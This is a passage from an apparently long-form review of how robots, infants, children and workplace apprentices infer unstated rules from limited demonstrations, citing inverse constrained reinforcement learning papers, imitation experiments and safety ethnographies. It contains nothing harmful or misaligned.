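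Anwar and colleagues extended the approach from grids to simulated robots with continuous movements. They replaced the list of small constraints with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed in each situation. The learner trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current estimates, lowers the estimates for things the policy does and the expert doesn't, and repeats. A penalty discourages unnecessary bans. A four-legged robot learned this way to stay out of an area behind its starting point. Anwar and colleagues then gave the learned constraint to a simpler robot with a different task and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, and both did as well as experts. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations but forbade so much that the robots earned less than robots trained without constraints.

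Seeing varied tasks demonstrated also helps. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A demonstrator who does both jobs will do many things that one job doesn't require, so the learner can stop suspecting that those things are forbidden. In the paper's simulations, learners inferred tighter constraints from demonstrations of several tasks.

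### When one demonstration is enough

One demonstration can still be enough to locate a rule if the learner already knows what kind of rule to look for. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) gave a learner the reward and specified that the simulated robot had to stay on one side of a boundary. From a single expert run, the learner estimated how the robot moves, then looked for the boundary that would make that run the best possible. For a running robot, it estimated the boundary at −2.98, close to the true position of −3. For a four-legged robot with the same boundary, its estimate was −2.05, and the expert runs for that robot were less consistent with optimal behaviour.

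When the form of the rule is unknown, Zhang and colleagues' learner makes small changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results, and keeps the versions that would have scored better. If the expert took the best permitted route, any version that scores better must break a rule. The learner can therefore use these versions as examples of violations without a robot having to commit one. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method averaged 0.43, even though it also had recordings that could include real violations. But learning a rule whose form is unknown takes far more data, and the harder robot tests used 50,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour for each task.

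The argument from better alternatives, like the penalty on actions that no demonstrator took, can lead a learner to treat the joiner's use of the hook as a rule, since letting the plug drop would save her a second. Scobee and Sastry's model is less likely to lead to this conclusion because it assumes that demonstrators sometimes waste a little time.

### Rules, likings and physical limits

All these calculations rely on knowing the goal. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is often reasonable, because it is usually easy to write down what to do but hard to write down what not to do. When the goal is also unknown, the reward ambiguity described in the previous section returns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can then fit the same demonstrations, which is why most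 methods assume a known reward.

The owner of the garden might just like the path. If she enjoys it enough to walk six extra steps for it, under the model she has a 98% chance of taking it even without a rule, so seeing her take it hardly helps the visitor tell whether she likes the path or is following a rule. If building work lengthens the path to 12 steps, an owner who only likes it will cut across the bed 88% of the time, whereas one who is following a rule will still walk around it. Liu and colleagues show that a robot's behaviour in new surroundings likewise depends on whether it explains a detour by a penalty or by a constraint.

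A learner can also tell likings from rules by watching other people, since likings differ between people and a norm is shared. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) builds this assumption into simulated agents that gather apples beside a river. When an agent leaves apples unpicked on someone else's land, the others count this as evidence of a norm against taking them, and they combine such evidence across the group. Similarly, if half of all people would prefer the garden path anyway, seeing five unrelated visitors take it multiplies the odds of a rule by 32. Five walks by the same owner are weaker evidence because they could all reflect one liking.

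The garden may also hold evidence of what people the visitor never saw have done. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a robot that infers people's preferences from the state of a place, by working out what they must have done to leave it that way. Intact flowers across the shortest route to a busy front door suggest that many people have walked around them. A learner who has seen only one demonstration could find out a good deal by looking around the workshop, though tidy surroundings are no better than behaviour for telling whether people are following a rule or share a taste.

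A person or robot may also leave something out of a demonstration because they physically can't do it. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a simulated robot watched its future partner carry an object with another robot, then took that robot's place on a new task. It had to work out the partner's physical limits, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. These limits aren't social rules, but inferring them has the same difficulty, because a movement the partner never made may have been impossible or merely unnecessary.

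In the hardest of three settings, where both robots had an arm on a moving base, the error in the inferred limits was 0.190 after one demonstration, where 0 means that every limit is correct. It fell to 0.130 after two demonstrations, 0.069 after four and 0.009 after eight. The two simpler settings had errors of 0.058 and 0.031 after one demonstration. Watching both robots helped, since the healthy one often moved differently to compensate for its limited partner. When the learner used only the limited robot's movements, the error after eight demonstrations in the hardest setting was 0.042 instead of 0.009.

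After those eight demonstrations, the pair completed 63% of the new tasks with obstacles in that setting, compared with 70% when Ye and colleagues told the robot its partner's true limits. A cloned policy completed none. But they had also given the robot the goals, how the machines moved and how they chose their actions, along with a list of 475 possible sets of limits to pick from. Nobody has such a list of a workshop's norms, and people sometimes break rules, whereas a jammed joint limits a robot every time.

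Even when something really is forbidden, the demonstrator's physical ability can distort what the learner infers. If a cyclist needs two metres to stop, it's already too late when she is one metre from the flowerbed and riding straight at it, so a careful cyclist avoids that situation as strictly as the bed itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that a learner can't use safe demonstrations to tell forbidden situations from those where breaking the rule has become inevitable. Under their assumptions, a perfect learner forbids both. They trained constraints on about 200 demonstrations each from an agile simulated vehicle and a sluggish one, steering around the same obstacle, and the learned forbidden area was larger for the sluggish one. A robot that can stop instantly would therefore stay farther from the flowerbed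 than necessary if it had learned the rule from the cyclist.

### Demonstrations that contain no violations, or the wrong ones

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to obey the rule being learned. If one person steps on the flowerbed to fetch a ball, the algorithm can no longer infer a ban on stepping there. The joiner's unsafe sweeping causes the same problem, because her demonstration violates any constraint against it. The learner will conclude that sweeping is allowed, and may infer that it is required.

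A demonstrator who obeys every rule also never shows how serious a violation would be. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) addresses this by asking a person to sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and to indicate how far apart the groups are. In one example, a simulated vehicle loses 10 points for entering one area and 100 for entering another, and the learner has to recover both penalties from the sorted routes. The person needs some bad demonstrations to sort, which may be easy to get in a simulator but not with a running saw. The learner also needs to know the reward for the task itself.

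People often learn about rules from how others react when someone breaks them. Tan and Ong (2019) studied this in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* with 200 participants in the United States, about 50 of whom answered the relevant questions for each of two stories. In one story, a diner finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was more likely if the diner returned the tray, and less likely if the diner left it on the table. If an onlooker then asked the diner to return it, participants' belief in the norm rose again. Responses followed the same pattern in a story about littering, where the norm was a prohibition.

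## What do people infer from seeing an act once?

The adults who judged the restaurant story already knew what trays are for, but developmental psychologists study learners who know much less. They show an infant or small child an act, usually on an unfamiliar object, then hand over the object and record what the child does. In many experiments the demonstrator repeats the act three times in a row, so "once" means one short session, with no questions and no second day of watching.

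### Completing an act that failed

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether toddlers copy what an adult does or what he is trying to do. Meltzoff gave 40 children aged 18 months five objects, one at a time, including a small dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull and a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it. Ten children watched an adult succeed with each object. Ten watched him try and fail three times with each, without frowning or commenting. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, for example, and the stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then above. Another ten saw him handle the objects without attempting anything, and the last ten saw no demonstration.

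| What the child saw | Completed acts, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 38 |
| The adult failing | 40 |
| The adult only handling the objects | 10 |
| Nothing | 12 |

Children who saw only failed attempts to press the button pressed it themselves, about as quickly as those who had seen it done, whereas a policy cloned from the failures would miss it. Eight out of ten of these children completed the act with the first object, so they didn't need practice at the game.

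The positions of the three misses gave some information about the target, because the button lay between them. To test whether the movements alone were enough, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that tugged at the dumbbell and slipped off much as a hand does. In a new sample of children, 18 of the 30 who watched a person fail pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of the 30 who watched the device. He concludes that toddlers interpret people, but not machines, in terms of goals. However, no group saw the device succeed, so the study can't rule out that the children were less ready to learn anything from a machine.

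Either way, the toddlers acted as if the man had wanted to press the button and missed, rather than as if he had wanted to tap the box in three places. Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of observation can supply this kind of assumption about a person's competence, and these children were already making it at 18 months. When the adult merely handled the objects with no visible aim, nine of the ten children who saw this copied at least one pointless thing he did, such as pushing inwards on a dumbbell that didn't give.

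### The lamp and the blanket

In an earlier experiment, Meltzoff leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with his forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants aged 14 months did the same, though using a hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) suspected that the infants had noticed that his hands were free. They reasoned that an adult who uses her head when she could use her hands must have a reason, whereas an adult whose hands are full has no choice, so an infant with free hands needn't copy her.

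The same reasoning applies to the flowerbed, where a detour is evidence of a rule only if the owner could have taken a shorter way. Suppose an infant expects an adult with free hands to use her head every time if only a head works, but one time in twenty if a hand would also work. Seeing her use her head then multiplies the odds that the head is needed by 20. If her hands are full, the infant expects her to use her head in either case, so the odds don't change.

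Gergely and colleagues had an adult complain of the cold and ask for a blanket. For some infants she draped it over her shoulders, leaving her hands free, and for others she held it closed with both hands. She then lit a lamp with her forehead three times. When the infants returned a week later, 75% of those who had seen her hands free tried using their heads, compared with 27% of those who had seen her hands occupied. The better-known version, published in *Nature* the next year, gives 69% and 21%, which is consistent with 9 of 13 infants and 3 of 14.

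The theory of rational imitation doesn't straightforwardly predict something the infants did. All of them also touched the lamp with a hand, and nine of the twelve who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so they can't have thought the head was necessary. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants were trying to discover what the head was good for, or reminding the adult of her funny trick.

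Other psychologists have explained the difference between the groups without assuming that infants reason about the adult's choices. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue that a woman wrapped to the chin in a blanket is a strange sight that distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first replicated the original result. Then they had the adult wrap herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up, to let infants get used to the blanket. She kicked a ball to them instead of rolling it, which made it more obvious than before that her hands were unavailable. Rational imitation therefore predicts little copying, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head-touch. In another variation her hands were free, and two boxes with red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction. Copying fell to 8 of 15, too small a drop to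 distinguish from chance.

Distraction may not fully explain the original result. Of the eleven infants in the blanket group who didn't copy the head-touch, six pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling, which Gergely and colleagues take as a sign that they remembered the act. The reversal might also have occurred because, after five minutes of football with a woman who never used her hands, infants thought the game was to avoid using hands.

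A third explanation is balance. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with his head puts his hands on the table, so he may find the movement easier to copy from an adult whose hands are on the table too. Paulus and colleagues found that infants copied most when the adult's hands rested on the table, even if each hand held a ball. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that those results have other explanations. Balance also doesn't explain why infants copied the familiar woman in the blanket.

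The largest of these experiments found no difference. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care.

| Experiment | Copied the head-touch, hands free | Copied it, hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, repeat of the original | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
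| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | not tested | 11 of 15 |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 | not tested |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

With 63 infants, a gap as wide as the original would almost certainly have shown up. But the adult in this experiment didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the infants had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. Talking to the infants also seems to matter. Király and colleagues also reproduced the original gap (65% against 24%), but found that it shrank considerably when the adult neither spoke to nor looked at the infant.

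The original result therefore replicates under its original conditions, but it doesn't establish that one-year-olds reason about why an adult chose her method. The evidence that toddlers infer the goal behind someone's movements is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how an infant reacts to a blanket.

### Useless steps on a transparent box

As children get older, they understand more about how things work, but they also copy more steps that do nothing. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies of this habit in *‘Over-imitation’* and trace the research to a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten. An experimenter showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, using some steps that were necessary and others that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which is sensible for a learner who can't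 see the mechanism. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees dropped the useless steps, but the children kept copying them. Copying steps that seem useless can still help an apprentice, because some of them, such as unplugging a saw, are there for safety.

Psychologists have proposed three main reasons for over-imitation. Lyons, Young and Keil, who coined the term in 2007, suggested that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary, even when they can see the mechanism. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) favoured norm learning, in which children think that this is how one ought to open the box. Others say that children copy to be like the adult or to be liked, a motive psychologists call affiliation.

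Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed most of the social pressure by hiding the experiment. They put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid out a bolt on top of the box, poked a stick several times against a false ceiling, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to fetch a note. She put the note back and left. Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps, while 18 of 121 visitors who hadn't seen her did any of them. Adults copied about as much as children, and nobody suspected an experiment.

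Affiliation is a poor explanation here, because these visitors had little reason to please a stranger who had already moved on. Choosing between the other two explanations is harder. A visitor may have thought that the bolt had to come out, or that the exhibit was meant to work that way. Some may not have looked closely enough to form an opinion, since copying took only a few seconds.

Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested affiliation directly by giving children a reason to dislike one of three adults. Five-year-olds sat drawing with the adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Then either the adult who tore the picture or the one who comforted the victim showed the child how to fish a marble out of a transparent box with a magnetic rod. Before using the rod properly,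 she clapped, pushed a useless lever, tapped the rod on her palm and pressed a useless button. She told the child to do it however they liked and left the room. Another group of children got the box without a demonstration.

| Useless action | No demonstration (28 children) | Shown by the adult who tore the picture (33) | Shown by the adult who helped (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapping | 0% | 12% | 21% |
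| Pushing the lever | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Tapping the rod on the palm | 0% | 24% | 54% |
| Pressing the button | 11% | 67% | 82% |

Half of the children pushed the lever without having seen anyone do it, so most of the apparent copying of that step was probably play. The button step is better evidence, and the children copied it even from the adult who had behaved badly. Overall they copied the helpful adult slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. It was largest for tapping the rod, but that is weak evidence that affiliation drove the copying, because the action was picked from four after the results were known.

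A causal belief explains the button-pressing well, because a button on a box might do something, and an observer who isn't sure has good reason to press it. It explains the clapping and tapping badly, because neither involves touching the box. A norm would explain why a few children clapped after a demonstration, while alone in the room, and why none clapped without one.

The other adult then showed each child the short way, with no useless steps. Children who had first seen the helpful adult went from an average of 2.1 useless actions to 1.2, and those who had first seen the other adult went from 1.6 to 1.0. These drops would be expected if many of them had thought the steps were necessary and then learned they weren't. Schleihauf and Hoehl had predicted that children would stick more closely to the helpful adult's method. They point out that only the children who had first learned from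 her still did reliably more useless actions than the group with no demonstration. But the two groups that saw demonstrations didn't differ reliably from each other, and the direct test of the prediction found no reliable effect.

They nevertheless defend a mixed account, in which children quickly and unthinkingly copy steps that look plausible, such as pressing a button, but stop to consider odd ones, such as clapping, and social motives then influence what they do. Earlier work they cite gives some support to affiliation as a motive, because it found that children who have seen a shorter way keep doing the useless steps if the adult who taught them stays in the room. The evidence fits several motives whose strength depends on the step and on who is present, and it rules out any single motive as a complete explanation.

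Laboratory experiments may also overstate how much people over-imitate. Hoehl and colleagues note that a child in an experiment may copy everything to prove that she was paying attention, and that the games carry no penalty for wasting time. The zoo visitors over-imitated outside the laboratory, but they too were at leisure and playing with a game.

### From "she did it" to "you must"

A child who copies a useless step may have learned a norm, or may only be repeating what worked. A child who objects when somebody else does the job differently is more likely to have learned a norm. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) used this test on three-year-olds in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, with acts that no sensible rule could cover.

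Each child first played with a hand puppet called Max, who made obvious mistakes, such as trying to put a disc on a peg edgeways, so that the child could learn that correcting him was allowed. After Max went to sleep, a stranger who had been writing at the next table rummaged in her bag, laughed in surprise at what she found, and did something arbitrary with it. In one task she used the hooked end of a stick to pull an object towards her. She never looked at the child and went back to her writing. The child got a turn with the objects, and then Max woke up and moved the object the same way by another method, laying the stick on top of it and dragging. The researchers counted how many times the child protested in four such tasks.

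For a second group, the stranger made the same movement by accident, looking elsewhere and saying "Oops!" For a third, the adult leading the session sat with the child, made eye contact, said "Look!" and made the movement on purpose. Each group had 16 children.

Objects from a person's own bag might seem to have a proper use, so Schmidt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 new children, using rubbish instead. An adult pretended to find scraps on the child's chair, including a damaged snail shell and a crumpled sandwich paper, and threw them into a trash bag. Later an adult took them out, laughed, and improvised as before.

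| How the child saw the act | Average protests out of 4, things from a bag | Average protests out of 4, junk from the trash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult showed the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger did it on purpose | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

After seeing someone push a snail shell once, some children invented a rule about how to do it, though none existed, and applied it to someone who hadn't seen the act. They rarely did this when the act was an accident. An accidental movement is equally likely with or without a rule, so it gives an observer no evidence about whether one exists.

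After a deliberate act by the stranger, children protested in only 28% of tasks with things from the bag and 20% of tasks with the junk. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy, and they had already excluded three children from each experiment for never correcting or helping Max in the warm-up. They also counted several kinds of protest, including "You should not do it this way!", which clearly expresses a norm, and "He does it differently!", which might only be an observation.

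Their main statistical test pooled the children who had been shown the act with those who had watched the stranger do it on purpose, and compared this combined group with the accident group. For learning by watching, the most important comparison is between the stranger's deliberate and accidental acts. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a difference of about 1.8 standard errors in the first experiment and 2.0 in the second. Neither result would be convincing alone, but together they make chance an unlikely explanation.

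By Bayes' rule, seeing an act once gives little support for the children's conclusion that it is compulsory. If people skip an optional act half the time, one sighting only doubles the odds. A child who still draws that conclusion started out expecting adults' deliberate acts to follow rules.

The adult's manner can strengthen this expectation. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had a man perform similar acts for 64 three-year-olds. He handled the objects confidently with half of them, as if he had done this many times, and seemed to make it up on the spot with the other half. When the puppet did something else, the children who had seen him act confidently protested in 2.47 of four tasks on average, compared with 1.13 for the others. Whether he addressed the child or ignored her made no difference.

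Children also copied the confident man more faithfully, so perhaps they protested only because the puppet wasn't doing what they had just done. But among children who had copied the man fully, those who saw the confident version still protested more, in 70% of tasks compared with 42% for the others.

A joiner who has changed a thousand blades unplugs the saw, hangs up the plug and sweeps the bench, all with that kind of confidence. The apprentice would infer from her manner that there is a way of doing things here, but he couldn't tell from it which steps belong to it.

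Older children also infer rules about behaviour they haven't seen. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of an invented neighbourhood. Half saw people doing helpful things, such as cleaning up graffiti, and half saw matching bad behaviour, such as spraying it. The children then estimated how many people there would do each of five things, such as recycle or keep a library book forever. The two groups' answers differed sharply, though three of the five things hadn't appeared in the slides. The norms the children inferred also predicted how much they gave to a child from that neighbourhood in a sharing game, though the slides had shown nothing about giving. Their willingness to help the experimenters afterwards depended on the norms they perceived at home.

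These children were judging what people usually do, which isn't always what people think they should do. An apprentice who sees a swept bench could similarly infer that people in the workshop are careful, and so that they check the guard and wear gloves. They might be careful and still not wear gloves.

### What a teacher leaves out

In Schmidt's experiments, teaching made no reliable difference to whether children inferred a rule. But teaching does affect what children think is left to find out. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues found that teaching preschoolers one function of a toy made them search less for its other functions.

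The children's reaction can be reasonable. Suppose half of all such toys have a hidden second function, and a teacher who knows of one would demonstrate it nine times out of ten. If she shows only the first function, the chance that there is a second falls from 50% to 9%. Now suppose the child watches someone who is just playing with the toy and would come across a second function only one time in ten. Seeing only one function then lowers the chance to just 47%, so it is still worth pressing things to see what happens.

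So a learner can infer more from what someone leaves out when she is teaching than when she isn't. That could help with prohibitions and optional steps, which are hard to learn from behaviour alone. If the joiner is teaching the apprentice and doesn't mention gloves, he can reasonably conclude that he doesn't need them, but he should conclude much less if he is only watching her work. The inference depends on the teacher knowing what the learner needs and remembering to show it. If an expert fails to teach precautions she no longer notices, a confident learner will stop looking for them too early.

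### The assumptions and their mistakes

People fill the gaps in a single demonstration with assumptions about the person giving it. The same assumptions can give the apprentice right and wrong answers within one job:

| What he assumes | Where it helps | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| She is trying to achieve something | Her spanner slips, and he knows not to copy the slip | She hums as she works, and he wonders what it is for |
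| Her deliberate steps are there for a reason | He unplugs the saw without knowing why | He goes looking for a hook |
| What she does is how it is done | He leaves the bench clear for the next person | He tells a colleague off for laying the plug on the table |
| A teacher shows what matters | He doesn't waste a morning testing every knob | He never asks about gloves |

Copying too much is often the cheaper mistake. If a step takes time $c$ to copy, skipping it when it was needed would lose time $L$, and $p$ is the chance that it was needed, copying pays whenever

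$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Hanging up a plug takes about a second. If an injury keeps the apprentice off work for a month, he loses about 160 working hours, or 576,000 seconds. He should therefore use the hook even if he thinks it has only a one in 500,000 chance of preventing such an injury. Hoehl and colleagues also describe over-imitation as normally highly functional, though it looks irrational when the box is transparent. Learners can also copy first and drop the useless steps later, as they come to understand the job.

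The calculation goes wrong when copying a step has a cost that the learner can't see, as sweeping does.

The assumption that people choose their methods for a reason usually serves learners well, but here it makes things worse. If the workshop's vacuum cleaner is broken, the learner can infer that the demonstrator used a broom because she had no choice, and that he should use a vacuum cleaner when he has one. He might explain a head-touch by a woman with her hands full in the same way. If the demonstrator uses the broom with a working vacuum cleaner beside her, he has reason to think that sweeping must be better.

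## How do apprentices learn rules that nobody states?

The children in these experiments had one short session to learn from, but an apprentice comes back the next day. He can see whether anyone else in the workshop uses the vacuum cleaner and how people react when he picks up a broom. Most of the evidence about this kind of learning comes from ethnographies, in which a researcher spends time at a workplace, watching people, asking questions and sometimes doing the job.

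Many of these researchers start from Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's theory, published in *Situated Learning* (1991), that people learn a trade by taking part in it. A newcomer joins a community of practice, a group of people who work together and share ways of doing and talking about the work. The newcomer starts at the edge, watching and doing small parts of real jobs, and gradually takes on more. They called this legitimate peripheral participation.

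An apprentice who starts with minor tasks sees much more than one demonstration. If he spends his first month fetching timber and clearing benches, he will see several people change saw blades, some of them in a hurry. His mistakes will do little harm, because nobody yet trusts him with a job where someone could lose a finger. If one colleague lays the plug on the saw table instead of hanging it on its hook, and nobody objects, he learns that the hook is probably optional, which he could not have learned from a joiner who always uses it.

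Machles (2004) explains in *A Qualitative Study of Situated Learning in Occupational Safety* that Lave and Wenger were describing how people learn whether or not anyone is trying to teach them. If a trainer tells new employees to wear safety glasses but nobody on the shop floor wears them, Machles argues, the lesson becomes irrelevant. Lave and Wenger's theory doesn't predict whether an apprentice will learn good habits or bad ones, so only field studies can show what newcomers pick up.

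### What newcomers watch, and what others tell them

*Learning, knowledge and authority on site* (Rooke and Clark, 2005) describes a researcher's 14 weeks working with a crew in Britain as they built a seven-storey concrete frame inside a former airship hangar. The crew told him that everyone who attached loads to the crane had a certificate, but a few weeks later they let him do it. After watching the others, he tried to attach one of the crane's hooks, and someone told him, "no, do it this way", with the open end facing outwards.

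He had presumably seen hooks facing outwards many times, along with dozens of other details that never varied. The correction told him which detail mattered. A joiner who watches her apprentice can help him in the same way. Suppose he lays the plug on the saw table. If the hook is compulsory, she will comment eight times out of ten, and if it is only her habit, she will comment one time in twenty. A comment then multiplies the odds that the hook is compulsory by

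$$\frac{P(\text{comment} \mid \text{compulsory})}{P(\text{comment} \mid \text{habit})} = \frac{0.8}{0.05} = 16,$$

and silence multiplies them by $0.2/0.95$, which cuts them to about a fifth. Correction is so informative because it covers things the joiner never does herself, which is also why engineers have experts correct robots.

The drawback is that the apprentice has to make the mistake first. On Rooke and Clark's site, two young workers had started taking down the moulds at the edge of a concrete floor before a more experienced man told them to put on safety harnesses. Another pair spent a morning on a similar job, trying not to go past the handrail, and got almost nowhere. A more experienced worker put on a harness and went over the edge. The pair had followed the precaution they could see, but didn't know the method for doing the job safely.

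Experienced workers also learned by trial and error when nobody on site yet knew the rules for a new method. The crew normally poured concrete with a pump, but for one floor they had to use a skip, a large bucket hanging from the crane. During the first pour, half a dozen people got in each other's way and risked tripping over the steel bars. The man who vibrated the wet concrete soon learned to wait until the skip and the people around it had moved on. The time needed to empty a skip fell from about 80 seconds to under 30, and the work looked less hurried.

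Silvia Gherardi and Davide Nicolini studied safety on an Italian building site. In their 2002 account, as summarised by Rooke and Clark, people practise safety as a habit and do not teach it explicitly. New workers watch others, ask suitable questions and try to copy them, and in time they learn to feel what is safe. *Toward a social understanding of how people learn in organizations* (Gherardi, Nicolini and Odella, 1998) uses the term "situated curriculum" for the social order that guides newcomers through a group's everyday work.

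A newcomer can learn something from the order in which he is given jobs. If the workshop has him sweeping on his first day but keeps him away from the saw until his second month, he can tell that people there think the saw is dangerous. He will be right about that, but he may wrongly conclude that the wood dust he sweeps up is harmless.

An apprentice can learn from other people's stories what happens when someone breaks a rule. He won't see an accident by watching a careful joiner, but a colleague who has lost a fingertip can describe one. Machles interviewed employees about the safety habits they had picked up outside formal training, and found that they learned from stories, passed them on, and chose their own mentors among their co-workers. One employee called the classroom great for the basics, but said the "real safety information" came from people on the floor.

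Supervisors' comments also affect how much risk apprentices accept. Lingard, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in their paper *Situated Learning*, interviewed 30 construction apprentices and 11 supervisors in Australia. They found that conversations between apprentices and supervisors influenced what apprentices learned about danger and how they then did the work, which suggests that classroom training may not be enough. The findings depend on what interviewees remembered and chose to report.

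In *Safety learning among young newly employed workers in three sectors*, Grytnes, Nielsen and colleagues (2021) followed 33 people aged 18 to 30 through their first three months in Danish metal workshops, care homes and supermarkets. They used observation and 95 interviews, spending one to three days at each workplace. Supervisors in the metal workshops called their method "watch and learn". New apprentices watched for a few days before joining in, and their colleagues added reminders. One apprentice said he had used a grinder a thousand times at school, but people still told him to wear his glasses and not to wear a T-shirt that could melt.

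Staff in the care homes explained more. Before entering a resident's room, an experienced colleague would tell the newcomer about that person's illnesses and what they could do alone, and apprentices regularly discussed difficult cases with their supervisors. Temporary workers got a much shorter introduction. On her second day, a student set out to walk a man to his room, expecting it to be simple. As they got near, she realised that she didn't know whether he wanted to sit, lie down or use the toilet, or whether he could manage by himself, although she had taken the course on moving patients. If a colleague who knew the man had shown her how to walk him to his room, the student might not have noticed that the colleague was relying on what she knew about him.

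Apprentices, who already knew more about their trades, got longer introductions than unskilled workers, whom employers expected to do the full job almost immediately. The supermarkets offered the least introduction. In one, a colleague who had been there a week pointed out the baler, the machine that crushes cardboard, and told a new employee, "You just press the yellow button." The researcher saw nobody explain it further. Lave and Wenger describe newcomers as starting at the edge of the work, but this employee had hardly any time there and was learning from someone almost as new as she was.

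### When the unwritten rule is the dangerous one

In one of the metal workshops, the researcher smelled burning metal. A qualified worker was drilling a stainless-steel bracket with a small grinder, without gloves, glasses or a mask, while an apprentice stood behind him and watched. When the researcher asked about the smell, the worker said the job was dangerous because it produced nanoparticles. He pointed to a ventilation pipe at the other end of the bench. "We have that, but we're just not good at using it," he said.

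The apprentice heard about the danger of grinding because a visitor had asked. Until then, he had watched a skilled man do what looked like an ordinary job in the usual way. The grinding continued after the warning. Another apprentice took special precautions only during the parts of grinding he considered riskier. Grytnes and colleagues found that young workers often learn about a danger only after they have met it, when the unsafe method already seems normal.

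The new employee at the supermarket also got good advice and a bad example. A manager told her to use a trolley so that she wouldn't have to lift heavy boxes. Later he came to help her and lifted two heavy boxes of nectarines off the floor, and nobody mentioned the trolley. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators never break the rules, would have inferred that lifting by hand was allowed. The employee had good reason to think so too. The norm in this shop seems to have been to work quickly.

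Apprentices can therefore infer a workplace's norms correctly and still learn to work unsafely. In *Voluntarily Put Themselves in Harm's Way*, Paap (2003) argues that construction has two sets of safety rules. Companies state the official ones and may even train people in them, but workers actually follow rules that balance speed against acceptable loss. Paap thinks they do so because of how the industry is organised, though researchers often blame a reckless culture among workers. The Danish scenes support Paap's view. The new employee ignored the trolley because her manager had shown her how people there moved boxes, not out of bravado.

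Silence from a supervisor can have the same effect. In the earlier calculation, the joiner commented on four out of five mistakes, so her silence was good evidence that the apprentice had done nothing wrong. If she is busy and comments on only one mistake in ten, her silence should lower the odds that a rule exists by about 5%. An apprentice who thinks the joiner is paying close attention will lower them by nearly 80%, and will soon believe that many unsafe shortcuts are acceptable.

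Danish carpentry apprentices learn to accept pain and danger as well as shortcuts. Grytnes examined how they deal with dangerous situations on building sites in *A sense of security* (2018). Pain, their relationships with co-workers and the importance of "getting the work done" affected how they responded. They learned to see danger as part of the job instead of removing it with lifting equipment or protective gear.

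*‘Not exactly by the book’*, based on ten months of fieldwork with carpentry apprentices in Denmark, describes how the apprentices reasoned about safety. They didn't believe that following the rules was enough to keep them safe. They tried to ignore the danger and concentrate on the task, because they thought worrying would make them less sure of themselves and so more likely to have an accident. This may be sensible for someone already on a roof, since fear could make them clumsy. But it is a poor way to deal with dust or heavy lifting, which harm workers however well they concentrate.

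Some apparent violations have a reason the learner can't see. Machles describes a training video, made for the American mine safety authorities, in which a respected miner works without safety glasses while dust and small stones fall on him. When the apprentice later asks why, the miner says he probably should have worn them, but the mine can be close to 100 degrees Fahrenheit with almost 100% humidity, so glasses fog up and cake with dust almost immediately. Instead, he wets the rock thoroughly beforehand, squints and turns his head down, and he says he has never injured his eyes doing the job.

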